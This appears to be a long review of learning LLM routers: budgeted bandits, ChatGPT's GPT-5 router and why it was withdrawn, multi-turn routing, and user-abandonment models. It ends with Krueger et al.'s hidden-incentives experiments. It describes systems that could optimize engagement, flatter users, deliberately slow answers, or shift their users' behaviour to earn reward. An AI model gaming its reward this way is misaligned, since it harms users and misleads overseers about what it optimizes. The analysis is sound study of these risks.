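| $0.125 | 339.0 | 329.6 | 184.2 | 150.8 |
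| $0.60 | 387.0 | 384.4 | 265.6 | 260.0 |

ADP-HT's lead is large on very tight budgets and nearly disappears on looser ones. Part of the lead probably comes from how Qin and colleagues adapted ParetoBandit. They set its exploration weight to 1.0, a hundred times Taberner-Miller's value. They also set its spending target as if every remaining task would need all four calls, which may be why it used only 81.5% of the MATH500 budgets on average, against 93.4% for ADP-HT. ADP-HT also had separate settings for each set of questions, while ParetoBandit used the same settings for both.

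Another test on RouterBench allowed only one call per task, so the target was not too low. At the largest budget, $80, ParetoBandit still scored only 15,893 points, while a simple router that ignored cost scored 20,341. Money was not scarce in that run, so the exploration weight or the fixed penalty of 0.3 more likely caused the lower score. The comparison is fair evidence that a rule for average cost is poorly suited to a budget that can run out, but weaker evidence about ParetoBandit as Taberner-Miller designed it.

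Much of ADP-HT's advantage comes from its rule for when to stop retrying a task. Without that rule, it solved 63 GPQA questions on a five-cent budget instead of about 130. Even with the rule, at the largest budget, 54% of the money went to the quarter of GPQA questions that it never solved. The tests used live model calls, but the questions came from a fixed list and a checking model reported each failure, so there were no users who could rephrase a question after a wrong answer or lose patience and leave.

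### What the loop trades off

Unlike a myopic bandit, ParetoBandit raises the penalty on later requests after an expensive answer, so it gives up quality on some requests to keep its long-run average cost under the ceiling. In that sense it is a closed-loop optimizer that trades present spending against future spending. It still doesn't look ahead, because λ reflects only past spending. Taberner-Miller notes that the standard guarantees for budgeted bandits don't cover this combination of rules, so the evidence that the router stays within budget is purely experimental.

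The objective adds up the quality of each answer, subject to a limit on average cost, but doesn't account for what users do after reading an answer. In a live service, this could work against the most demanding customers. Suppose a tenth of users send long, difficult questions that only Gemini handles well. The penalty often keeps the router from choosing Gemini, and some of these users leave. Average cost then falls, λ is at zero more often, and the remaining users get Gemini more often.

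The router's reward doesn't include these departures, but an operator could add them without changing the algorithm. Taberner-Miller allows the reward to be a judge's score, a user's rating or a measure of whether the task succeeded. ParetoBandit stores contexts so that it can wait hours for a rating, and it could use them to wait a day to see whether the user came back. If return visits were the reward, the same formulas would optimize for engagement within the spending ceiling.

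## ChatGPT's GPT-5 router: user signals in a live product

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a learning router. The router chose in real time between a fast model, meant for most questions, and a slower reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by that September, while none of the routers in the research papers had learned from live users.

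In the GPT-5 system card, which describes the release, OpenAI wrote that the router considers the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI also said the router was "continuously trained on real signals" and named three: when users switch models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness. It introduced the list with "including", so there may be other signals.

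### What the three signals measure

A switch happens when a user overrides the router, for example by sending a question to the reasoning model after a poor answer from the fast one. A switch is better evidence about routing than a thumbs down, which may mean only that no model would have done well. But at launch only paying subscribers could choose models from a menu, so the switches came from them, while the router also served everyone else.

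Users also tend to notice a long wait much more easily than a subtle error. Suppose the router makes both kinds of mistake equally often, sending 100 hard questions to the fast model and 100 easy ones to the reasoning model. If 20 of the users kept waiting switch to the fast model, but only 5 of those given wrong answers switch to the reasoning model, the router gets four times as much evidence for using less reasoning as for using more.

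Preference rates are harder to interpret because OpenAI hasn't defined them. They could come from thumbs up and down, or from users choosing between two answers side by side. Thumbs ratings could favour the fast model more, because a user may press thumbs down over a two-minute wait, while someone comparing two finished answers may not care which took longer.

The models that the router chooses between also change. On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", because users had found it too reserved. If people rate a warmer model higher, preference rates can rise without the answers becoming more accurate. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy (excessive flattery), the problem that had forced it to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that April.

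Measured correctness is the only one of the three signals that doesn't depend on users' opinions. It requires something to check the answer against, such as a known result or a test that code must pass, and much of what people ask a chatbot has neither. A router could learn from correctness that reasoning helps with equations, but it would learn little about whether reasoning helps with writing a letter to a landlord.

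The signals can therefore conflict, and what the router learns depends on their weights. Suppose that sending one type of question to the reasoning model raises correctness from 0.80 to 0.90 but lowers the preference rate from 0.70 to 0.64, because people dislike waiting. If the two weights sum to 1, the router learns to use the reasoning model for these questions only when the weight on correctness is above 0.375. Below that, it learns from the same data to use the fast model.

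### What "continuously trained" leaves open

OpenAI hasn't published those weights, the learning algorithm, how often the router updates, whether it explores, or whether its reward includes cost and waiting time. "Continuously trained" could describe a contextual bandit that updates after every rating, as PILOT is designed to do, or equally a router that OpenAI retrains every week on new logs and leaves unchanged in between, since both would improve over time.

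Outsiders can't tell from using ChatGPT whether OpenAI has changed the router, a threshold or either model, because these changes could all look the same to them. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's models are a black box and that even GPT-4 might have used routing. He added that systems combining several models date from around 2018. GPT-5's router was new in that OpenAI announced it and the signals it learns from.

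### Launch day and the backlash

GPT-5's router malfunctioned on launch day, according to *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. This made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was, since part of its ability depended on sending hard questions to the reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company was changing the router's decision boundary, which determines which model handles a request.

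Moving that line is like changing RouteLLM's threshold α, which the operator sets by hand. So at least one early change to ChatGPT's routing was apparently made by a person. The failure would also have been a hazard for an online router, because that day's ratings and switches partly reflected the fault. Anyone training on the logs would need to remove that day's data or give it less weight.

Many users were angry, though not only about routing. OpenAI had also replaced several older models, including GPT-4o, whose tone some people were attached to. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* mentions complaints about a "lobotomized" chatbot with less personality. The router was supposed to replace the menu of models, which Altman had earlier said OpenAI hated as much as users did. OpenAI brought the menu back five days after launch, according to its *ChatGPT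 release notes*, with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes for GPT-5, and GPT-4o for paying users.

The return of GPT-4o made model switches a less reliable signal of routing mistakes. A subscriber might have switched to GPT-4o because she missed its tone, and a router that treated every switch as a correction would have learned that it had made a mistake even if it had routed her prompt well.

Even so, the router had a large effect on which models people used. Shortly after launch, Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Some of the increase may have come from people trying out a new release, and Plus subscribers could also pick the reasoning model themselves. But so few free users had used reasoning models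 before that the rise is hard to explain without the router. The figures don't show whether people got better answers.

### Users who write for the router

OpenAI designed the router to respond to phrases in the prompt such as "think hard about this." Free users, who had no model menu at launch, could use such a phrase to ask for the slower model.

This is a user loop, because people who learn what the router responds to may change how they write. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests need the reasoning model. At first, mostly people with hard questions use the phrase, so it appears in 50 hard requests and 10 easy ones, and about 83% of the requests that contain it need reasoning. Later, using the phrase becomes a habit. It then appears in 80 hard requests and 320 easy ones, so only 20% of the requests that contain it need reasoning.

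A frozen router that always followed the phrase would now send 400 requests to the expensive model, 320 of them unnecessarily. An online router could learn to give the phrase less weight, but then people with hard questions would lose a useful way to ask for more effort. They might try stronger wording, which would restart the cycle.

OpenAI hasn't published how often people used such phrases or whether the habit spread, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect also favours people who know to use them. Someone who has never heard of reasoning models may get the fast model for a difficult medical problem described in two plain sentences, while an experienced user gets the slow one for a trivia question.

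### When a switch should not count as a mistake

In late September OpenAI began testing a second use of routing. Responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might move sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system switched models one message at a time, even when the user had chosen another model.

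The signals that train a router to judge difficulty can work against safety routing. A distressed user who wants GPT-4o's warmer replies may switch back to it and rate the new answers badly. A router that learned from those switches and ratings would stop moving such users to another model, even though the safety rule is meant to move them. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping the safety rule out of the training, but it hasn't said whether it did.

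On 3 October, after updating GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, OpenAI said that Instant now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did. To give faster responses, OpenAI said it would route these conversations to Instant instead when the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning.

### Why OpenAI removed automatic switching

On 11 December 2025, four months after launch, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users on the free plan and Go, a cheap subscription. They now got the fast model, by then GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI announced the change in its notes on GPT-5.2 and said the aim was "to maximize choice".

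According to The Decoder, WIRED noticed the change and reported two further explanations. An unnamed source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the company might bring the router back once the technology improved.

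"To maximize choice" is the weakest of these explanations, because free users could already choose the reasoning model and only lost the option of having ChatGPT choose for them. Almost none of them had used reasoning before the router. If they stopped using it again, most of the rise that Altman had reported would have disappeared.

Cost is a plausible reason for the change, and Gizmodo gives it in its headline. Reasoning models are expensive to run, and people on the free plan pay nothing for the extra computation. OpenAI also removed switching from the cheapest plans first, which fits this explanation. But Gizmodo inferred this, and OpenAI had not answered its questions by the time of publication.

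Cost alone explains later events less well. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free and Go users unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, and a "Think" button that runs on Luna, the cheapest model of its GPT-5.6 family. Reasoning was now cheap enough to offer to everyone on request, but OpenAI didn't bring automatic switching back, and in September it removed automatic switching from Plus and Pro too. This suggests that something besides cost mattered, though cost could still have been a factor, since people request reasoning less often than a router assigns it.

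There is better evidence that waiting mattered. In September 2025 OpenAI let subscribers choose how long GPT-5 Thinking would reason, after complaints that it took too long, and made a shorter setting the default. In January 2026 it shortened the thinking time of two settings for GPT-5.2, saying it had "observed users prefer faster responses". In February it shortened the thinking time of one of them again, based on testing. All these changes affected people who had selected Thinking themselves. Free users whom the router had moved to a slow model without asking were probably less patient.

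If waiting was the problem, the unnamed source and OpenAI may have been describing the same data. People who get slow answers may come back less often, which one person at the company could call a fall in daily active users and another could call a preference for the standard experience. But the two descriptions have different implications for whether users benefited. Return visits don't show whether a person who left after two minutes wanted a quick reply or missed an answer that would have saved her from a mistake.

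The Decoder argues that OpenAI should teach people that slower answers are often better, and that the "Answer now" button, which cuts the reasoning short, makes sense only as a way to increase engagement. The claim about the button goes too far, because someone whose simple question was sent to the slow model has a good reason to press it. But The Decoder is right that people often can't tell which questions are worth the wait.

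The account comes from one unnamed person and was reported by one outlet. OpenAI has not published the size of any fall in daily users or an experiment comparing people with and without the router. Any fall could therefore have had other causes, including the complaints about GPT-5's personality.

### The company and the router had different objectives

If the source is right, OpenAI removed the router because of an engagement metric that the router itself did not use. The router had increased the use of slow models. A router rewarded for daily visits might have learned to send impatient people to the fast model before they gave up, and OpenAI would then have had less need to remove it.

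A company can therefore optimize engagement even if none of its routers do. Its decision to remove a router can work like one step of an outer optimization loop, without the router ever receiving information about return visits.

OpenAI's decision was also much cruder than what a router would learn. A router trained on return visits might have found that programmers will wait for a correct answer and that people who ask for recipes won't. The change gave both groups the fast model by default. Because it switched the router off on those plans, the router could also no longer learn to increase engagement there.

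OpenAI could instead have kept the router and also rewarded it for return visits, which would have made it more like YouTube's recommenders. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it did this. But the system card's list of signals is open-ended, and outsiders can't check whether return visits were among them.

Removing the router also made ChatGPT less safe, according to The Decoder and Gizmodo, because the router had moved people in distress to models that could handle such conversations better. OpenAI had made part of that change on 3 October, when it began sending these conversations to the fast model for people using Auto. In December, OpenAI defended itself by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety tests than its predecessor.

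Some commentators have speculated that OpenAI built the router for advertising, so that it could recognize valuable questions, such as those about products, and use more computation on them. OpenAI began testing advertisements on the free and Go plans in February 2026, two months after it removed automatic switching from those plans, so its advertising business did not depend on the router. OpenAI also says that it generates answers independently of advertising. However, advertising makes each visit by a free user worth more, which gives OpenAI a stronger reason to care about daily use.

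### Automatic model choice in late 2026

OpenAI removed the router from its paid consumer plans more gradually.

| Date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Automatic switching | Automatic switching, or the user's choice |
| 11 December 2025 | Fast model unless the user selects Thinking | Automatic switching, or the user's choice |
| 17 March 2026 | No change | Automatic switching becomes an optional setting |
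| 14 September 2026 | No change | The user's choice, with automatic switching only for safety |

OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated in October 2026 that asking ChatGPT to "think harder", a phrase people had learned to use with the router, also no longer changes the thinking level on Plus or Pro plans. The phrase may still affect the wording of the answer.

Automatic switching remains available mainly in the versions that organizations buy. As of the November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT Business still had a setting that lets the system use extra thinking when the user has selected the fast option. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, administrators may have controls for automatic routing, depending on their workspace.

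ChatGPT also still switches models by fixed rules. On the $200 Pro plan, someone who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro is automatically moved to a cheaper model. Like a router, this saves money, but the switch depends on how much people have used the service, not what they ask, and it needs no feedback.

Most consumers now choose how long a model thinks. GPT-6 Sol covers every level from Instant to Extra High on the paid plans that include them, and Luna handles both quick and longer answers for free users. OpenAI said at launch that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. It has largely done so in ordinary chat, although Pro users can still pick a separate model for the hardest tasks.

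The models now do part of the router's job. OpenAI said in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 Instant would reason lightly on difficult questions, without switching to another model. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT's chat mode in October 2026, can begin to answer while it is still thinking. If that works well, people have less reason to leave during a long answer, as they reportedly did with the router.

A model that decides how long to think has to trade off quality against delay, as the router did. If developers reward it for high ratings and slower answers get lower ratings, it could learn to stop early on questions where more thought would have helped, and there would be no separate router to inspect.

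OpenAI also continues to set the defaults. It says it adjusts thinking time through ongoing experiments to find the best balance between quality and speed. These experiments can act as an outer loop even without a router. OpenAI doesn't say whether they count return visits. It does disclose that since August 2026 it has ranked ChatGPT plugins partly by whether people keep using them after installing them, a measure of engagement.

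## Users who rephrase, wait or leave: two models of how people respond to routing

If the report about ChatGPT's daily users is right, ChatGPT's router changed how often people came back. The routers in the research papers don't account for this effect, but two papers published in 2026 do model users' reactions. In one, a user who gets a bad answer changes the prompt and tries again. In the other, the user may give up, in which case the provider incurs a penalty.

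### When each answer changes the next prompt

Poon, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution*, study a router that gets several attempts at each question. After every answer the user reports whether she is satisfied. If she isn't, the prompt changes and the router chooses again. The new prompt can include the failed answer, the user's edits or text that the service adds. In symbols,

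xₕ₊₁ = g(xₕ, aₕ, Rₕ, rₕ)

where xₕ is the context at attempt h, aₕ is the chosen model, Rₕ is its answer and rₕ is the user's verdict (1 or 0). Poon and colleagues assume that the router can't learn the function g. To predict how someone will rewrite a prompt after reading an answer, they argue, the router would have to reason about as well as a language model.

Their router therefore doesn't plan ahead. It runs LinUCB at each attempt as if the current prompt were a new request. They measure its performance by myopic regret, which adds up, over all questions and attempts,

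(expected reward of the best model for the current prompt) − (expected reward of the chosen model)

An alternative is to compare the router with the best sequence of models for each question. But six models and four attempts give 1,296 possible sequences, and scoring the untried ones would require knowing g.

Poon and colleagues prove that myopic regret grows no faster than roughly d√(KTH), where d is the number of features, K the number of models, T the number of questions and H the maximum number of attempts. As with ordinary LinUCB, average regret shrinks towards zero if rewards are linear, but the guarantee is weak for a small service. With the paper's 384 features, six models and four attempts, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 221,000 questions.

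### What myopic regret leaves out

Suppose Model A satisfies 50% of users on the first attempt and Model B satisfies 45%. When A fails, its wrong answer misleads the next model, and even the best second attempt succeeds only 20% of the time. When B fails, its partial working helps, and the best second attempt succeeds 50% of the time. Starting with A satisfies 60% of users within two attempts, while starting with B satisfies 72.5%.

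Yet starting with A has no myopic regret, while starting with B has a regret of 0.05 per question. The measure compares the second attempt only with other models' attempts at the same prompt, so it doesn't count the harm A's first attempt did to that prompt. A router could have zero myopic regret and still satisfy fewer users than one that chose the first model by its effect on both attempts.

An experiment in the 2025 version of the paper suggests that earlier answers do matter. Poon and colleagues gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 60 problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. It solved 20% alone and 25% when it could see an attempt by a weaker model, Mistral-Small. In eight cases Gemini succeeded only after seeing Mistral's wrong answer, and in three cases it succeeded only without Mistral's attempt. A split of eight to three could easily be chance. The counts also don't match the percentages,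 which imply a gain of three problems rather than at least five.

The reward is still fairly safe with regard to engagement. The router earns at most one point per question, when the user is satisfied, and then the round ends, so it can't gain by drawing out a conversation.

### Four attempts and an answer key

Poon and colleagues tested three versions of their router on four sets of exam and maths questions. Greedy LinUCB ignores cost. The budget-aware version picks the model with the highest estimated reward per dollar that still fits the question's budget. The early-answer version, which has no proven regret bound, tries to use strong models first because users may lose interest if the first attempts fail.

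| Version | Correct at first attempt | Correct within four attempts | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy LinUCB | 47.9% | 72.0% | 2.52 |
| Budget-aware | 52.4% | 69.2% | 2.04 |
| Early-answer | 71.1% | 74.8% | 1.58 |

MixLLM scored 64.3%, and MetaLLM, another router based on LinUCB, scored 57.3%. Both routers also had up to four attempts, but after a failure they sent the same prompt to the same model again. The comparison is therefore evidence of the benefit of switching models and showing them the failed answers, but not that Poon and colleagues' router learned better than the other two. Greedy LinUCB's first attempts were slightly worse on average than always using Gemini-2.0-Flash, which scored 50.9%.

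No users took part. On three of the four sets, DeepSeek-R1 compared each answer with the correct one, and the next model received a fixed template identifying the wrong attempts. Real users often don't know which attempts were wrong. On multiple-choice questions, this information also rules out an option.

The early-answer version's results are hard to believe. It solved 60.4% of the AIME problems at the first attempt, although each of the six models alone solved between 1.7% and 20%. Those six scores add up to 60%, so even a perfect router could get near 60.4% only if the models solved almost entirely different problems. Poon and colleagues don't explain this. The version's low number of attempts is partly due to its budget. On one set of maths problems it left 12% unsolved but averaged only 1.01 attempts, so it must usually have stopped after one failure.

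### Planning for a whole conversation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, try different models at each turn and see how the conversation continues, which Poon and colleagues consider infeasible. They can do this because they use a language model to simulate the user. Each simulated user has a checklist of things she wants. Another model scores each item as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the reward for a turn is the increase in the total score.

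In one comparison, a greedy router tried each model on the current turn and kept the best result, while a planning router searched several turns ahead. With three Qwen models, the greedy router completed 83.9% of the checklist items and the planning router 89.8%. With three Llama models, the figures were 79.7% and 86.5%. Neither router could run in a real service, because both rely on simulated outcomes to choose a model.

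Zhang and colleagues then trained DialRouter, a small router that works without search, to imitate the planner's choices. It completed 83.3%, compared with 79.8% when trained on greedy choices. This is better evidence that planning helps, because neither version could search during the test. But the same simulator and scoring model produced both the training data and the test results, so the gain may be smaller with real people.

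The planning router's conversations were about as long as the greedy router's. It planned further ahead, but its reward was based on completed items rather than time or messages, so prolonging a conversation did not by itself increase the reward.

Early choices also affect later costs. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, and switching models loses this discount. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) cites Claude Sonnet prices of $3.00 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. Rereading a 20,000-token conversation would cost 0.6 cents with Sonnet, but 2 cents after a switch to a model that charges $1.00 per million new tokens, even though that model has the lower list price.

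Other recent work also credits routing choices with their later effects. *MTRouter* (2026) chooses a model at each turn to maximize a final score within a budget. *Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (2026) learns from logs and uses the final outcome to value earlier choices, much as YouTube's SlateQ does with later viewing. Both routers consider outcomes only within a single task or conversation, so they don't count a return visit the next day.

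### A user who can give up

Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, models a provider with a standard model and a reasoning model, and one subscriber with a task. The task is worth V to her if it succeeds. Each pass, meaning one attempt by a model, succeeds with probability p, costs her a delay t and costs the provider c in computing. If she abandons the task, the provider pays a penalty P, which stands for the future revenue it expects to lose if she cancels. All these amounts are in the same units. The net value of a pass to the user is

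ξ = V·p − t

The provider moves first, choosing which model gets the task and the probability s that the task moves to the reasoning model if the standard model fails. The user knows this policy and decides whether to leave after a failure. Her best response depends on the two net values.

| Positive net value | What the user does after a failure |
|---|---|
| Both models | Stays, whatever the router does |
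| Neither model | Leaves |
| Reasoning model only | Stays if the task starts there or if escalation is likely enough |
| Standard model only | Stays if escalation is unlikely, leaves if it is likely, and leaves some of the time in between |

The last row may describe ChatGPT's impatient free users. For them, the promise of a better model is a reason to leave.

Take a task with V = 1, a standard model with a success rate of 0.3 and a delay of 0.4, and a reasoning model with a success rate of 0.8 and a delay of 0.5. The net values are −0.1 and 0.3, so only the reasoning model is worth waiting for. It needs 1.25 passes on average to succeed, so reaching it is worth 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375 to the user. Another pass with the standard model is worth −0.1. Staying pays if

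0.375·s − 0.1·(1 − s) > 0

which holds when s is above 0.1/0.475, or about 21%.

### Keeping the user without helping her

The provider minimizes

expected computing cost + P × probability that the user abandons the task

The second term adds retention to the objective. Whether this helps the user depends on which model has the lower cost per solved task, c/p. The table applies Mahmood's formulas to the example with two sets of computing costs. The last column shows the task's value to the user minus all her waiting.

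| Cost per pass, standard and reasoning | Penalty P | Provider's cheapest policy | User's response | User's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | Below 0.41 | Standard, no escalation | Leaves after a failure | −0.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | Above 0.41 | Standard, 21% escalation | Stays | −0.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | Below 0.43 | Standard, no escalation | Leaves after a failure | −0.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | Above 0.43 | Reasoning from the start | Stays | 0.375 |

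With the first set of costs, the standard model is cheaper per solved task (0.33 against 0.50). If the penalty for losing the user is high, the provider escalates just often enough to stop her leaving. She always gets her answer eventually, but the average delay is 1.1 for a task worth 1, and she is no better off than if she had left after the first failure. With the second set, the reasoning model is cheaper per solved task, and the same penalty leads the provider to give her the model she wants.

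Mahmood calls the difference between the user's best policy and the provider's choice the misalignment gap, which is 0.475 in the first two rows. If both net values are positive, the gap disappears only when the same model is both cheaper and faster per solved task. P has no effect in that case because the user never leaves.

So a user can end up waiting longer because she is more patient. Suppose the task is worth 2 instead of 1, and the costs are 0.1 and 0.4. Both net values are positive, so the provider uses the standard model every time, however high P is. The user waits 1.33 on average, compared with 0.625 if the provider used the reasoning model. She also waits longer than the user whose task is worth 1, whom a provider with a high P sometimes has to escalate.

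### Slowing models down on purpose

A low P can give the provider a reason to make its models slower. Every attempt costs the provider money, but a user on a fixed subscription pays nothing extra to try again. Mahmood proves that if P is no higher than the cheaper model's cost per solved task, slowing a model until its net value is negative never raises the provider's costs and can lower them.

With P at 0.1, the patient user costs the provider 0.33 on average at normal speed, because she keeps trying until the standard model succeeds. If the provider raises that model's delay from 0.4 to just over 0.6, she leaves after the first failure. This roughly halves the provider's cost, to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17, and lowers her chance of finishing the task from 100% to 30%. Mahmood describes this as a hidden price increase.

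How likely this is in practice depends on how much the provider loses when a user leaves. Suppose a solved task costs 2 cents in computing and a subscriber is worth $100 in future revenue. The incentive disappears if abandoning one task raises the subscriber's chance of cancelling by more than 1 in 5,000, which is probably the case for most paying customers. The incentive is more plausible for free users who bring in little revenue, or for people who can't easily switch to another service. Mahmood gives no evidence that any provider acts on it. The paper suggests letting users choose their own model as one protection, along with guarantees from providers and users' readiness to cancel.

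### One user, a known policy and fixed success rates

Mahmood's results are theorems, without data from users, and some depend heavily on the assumptions. One assumption is that the user can't decline the first attempt. In the example, the user ends up at −0.1, so she would do better never to ask. After several experiences like this, real users would stop bringing such tasks to the service.

The assumption that success rates stay fixed is also doubtful. It implies that a patient user always succeeds in the end, even with a weak model. In Poon and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, Greedy LinUCB solved 59% of the questions at the first attempt, but only 36% of the remaining questions at the second and about 27% at the third, presumably because the harder ones were left. If the reasoning model's success rate in the example fell from 0.8 to 0.4 after a failure, another pass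 would have a net value of −0.1, and even waiting for it would no longer make sense.

Users also don't know the escalation rate, and Mahmood suggests that they would act on an estimate from experience. If the provider escalated exactly 21% of failures, about 65% of users who judged by ten failures would see two escalations or fewer and leave. A provider that wanted to keep most users would have to escalate more often, so hiding the policy could help users here.

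With many users, a single escalation rate can't make staying barely worthwhile for everyone. In the example, a user whose task is worth 0.8 needs a rate of 48%, while one whose task is worth 1.2 needs only 6.5%. If the provider sets the rate for the first user, the other gets better service than she needs to stay. A personalized router could remove that extra service by learning how much each person will put up with.

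Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, show that a provider could estimate some of these preferences. They model many users who divide their requests among competing services and slow those services down for one another. When fitted to traffic from OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' language models, their model explained about 90% of the variation in traffic. But those users see prices and can choose between services, while Mahmood's user faces a single provider that chooses the language model for her.

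### What a router would learn from departures

In Mahmood's model, the provider knows every number in advance. An online router would have to learn from outcomes, and exploration might not find the provider's best policy. Suppose computing costs are 0.1 and 0.4, and the router starts by never escalating. Users have learned that a failed task won't go to the reasoning model, so they leave after the first failure, and the router gets no second requests on which to try escalation. Even if some users stayed and the router escalated 5% of their failures, that rate would be too low to change anyone's behaviour.

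The router could still try the reasoning model on first requests. If it attributes the full cost of the task, including the penalty, to the first model it chooses, then the standard model costs 0.1 + 0.7·P and the reasoning model costs 0.5. It will learn to start with the reasoning model if P is above 0.57. This costs the provider more than its best policy, 21% escalation, which costs 0.39, but it raises the user's total from −0.1 to 0.375.

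A company could find that policy with an outer loop that A/B tests different escalation rates. If the tests ran long enough for users to notice their group's rate, the company could pick the lowest rate that kept people from leaving.

Researchers have also built user departures into bandit models. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders whose dissatisfied users may leave for good, so each choice affects how many more the system gets to make. If all users are alike, an existing algorithm with an uncertainty bonus is optimal. With two types of user, simple approaches fail because the system must work out a user's type before the user leaves. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) finds that the best policy is more cautious when users are likely to leave. A router that accounted for departures would explore less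 with new or impatient users and more with those it expects to stay.

A live router would also have trouble telling when a user had abandoned a task, because users may stop writing either when they have what they need or when they give up. Mahmood suggests that the provider can recognize a failure when the user sends a follow-up or complains, but a user who gives up may do neither. Counting every silence as success would reward the router for answers that made people give up quickly, while counting it as abandonment would reward the router for keeping satisfied people in the conversation. An operator might use return visits to tell the two apart, but the retention term would then measure engagement.

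## The hidden-incentives experiments: when a short-sighted learner acts for the long run

The provider in Mahmood's model tries to keep users because its objective penalizes losing them. A myopic router has no such penalty, but it might still learn to influence who comes back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested a similar possibility on very small learning problems. Plain myopic learners almost always acted myopically. But when an outer loop repeatedly copied the most successful learners, many of them came to give up reward now for more later, although each learner's own update rule was still myopic.

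### Incentives that a learner does not use

Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift, which covers changes that a system causes in who uses it and what those people want. Causing such a shift can be the whole purpose of a system. A collision alarm that works well causes drivers to brake, so it encounters fewer collisions. But for a news recommender that is supposed to predict clicks, changing the readers is a way of cheating.

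Suppose a reader clicks on sport 40% of the time, politics 35% and music 25%. The recommender's best single guess, sport, is right 40% of the time. If weeks of sport stories raise sport to 70% of her clicks, the same guess is right 70% of the time, although the recommender has learned nothing new about her original interests.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often mean by an incentive:

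- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is revealed if the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

A hidden incentive is present but not revealed. For example, a short-sighted news recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, because its accuracy would rise without them. This incentive is hidden if the update rule never connects a recommendation with the later mix of readers.

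It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden from a learner. A recommender that drives nobody away may not have learned how to. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers write for their code.

### A wrong prediction that makes the next one easier

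In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers, X and Y, in each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for the current round is always zero. Y has a variance of 1. X has a variance of σ² in the hard state and is zero in the easy state. If the learner guesses more than 0.5 for Y, the next round is in the easy state.

If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an expected loss of 1 on each number, or 2 per round. If it always guesses just over 0.5 for Y instead, its loss on Y rises to about 1.25, but its loss on X is zero from the next round on. Its total loss per round then falls from 2 to about 1.25.

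A learner passes if it keeps its guess for Y close to zero. Ordinary gradient descent should pass, because each update reduces only the error on the current round.

### A prisoner's dilemma against the learner's past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous action.

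| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting raises the present round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1, whatever the learner did before. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is therefore better for any learner that gives the next round more than half the weight of the present one. With γ at 0, the next round has no weight, so the learner should defect.

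Defection is the desired result in this test, because a learner that cooperates is acting for a later reward it was supposed to ignore. The learner's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, the method behind one of YouTube's recommenders, but with γ set to 0.

### What the outer loop changed

Krueger and colleagues used population-based training as the outer loop, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At set intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. It copies parameters as well as settings, so it controls the learners' behavior more than ordinary tuning does.

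The learners in both tests almost never acted for the long run without the outer loop, but often did with it, especially when populations were large and copying was frequent. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate, and frequent copying spreads its parameters sooner.

One reason is that an outer loop can evaluate learners over a longer period than their own updates cover. In the ten rounds after a cooperation, a steady cooperator earns 0 in total. A steady defector earns 0.5 in the first round and −0.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of −4. Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation with a different outer loop, which used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

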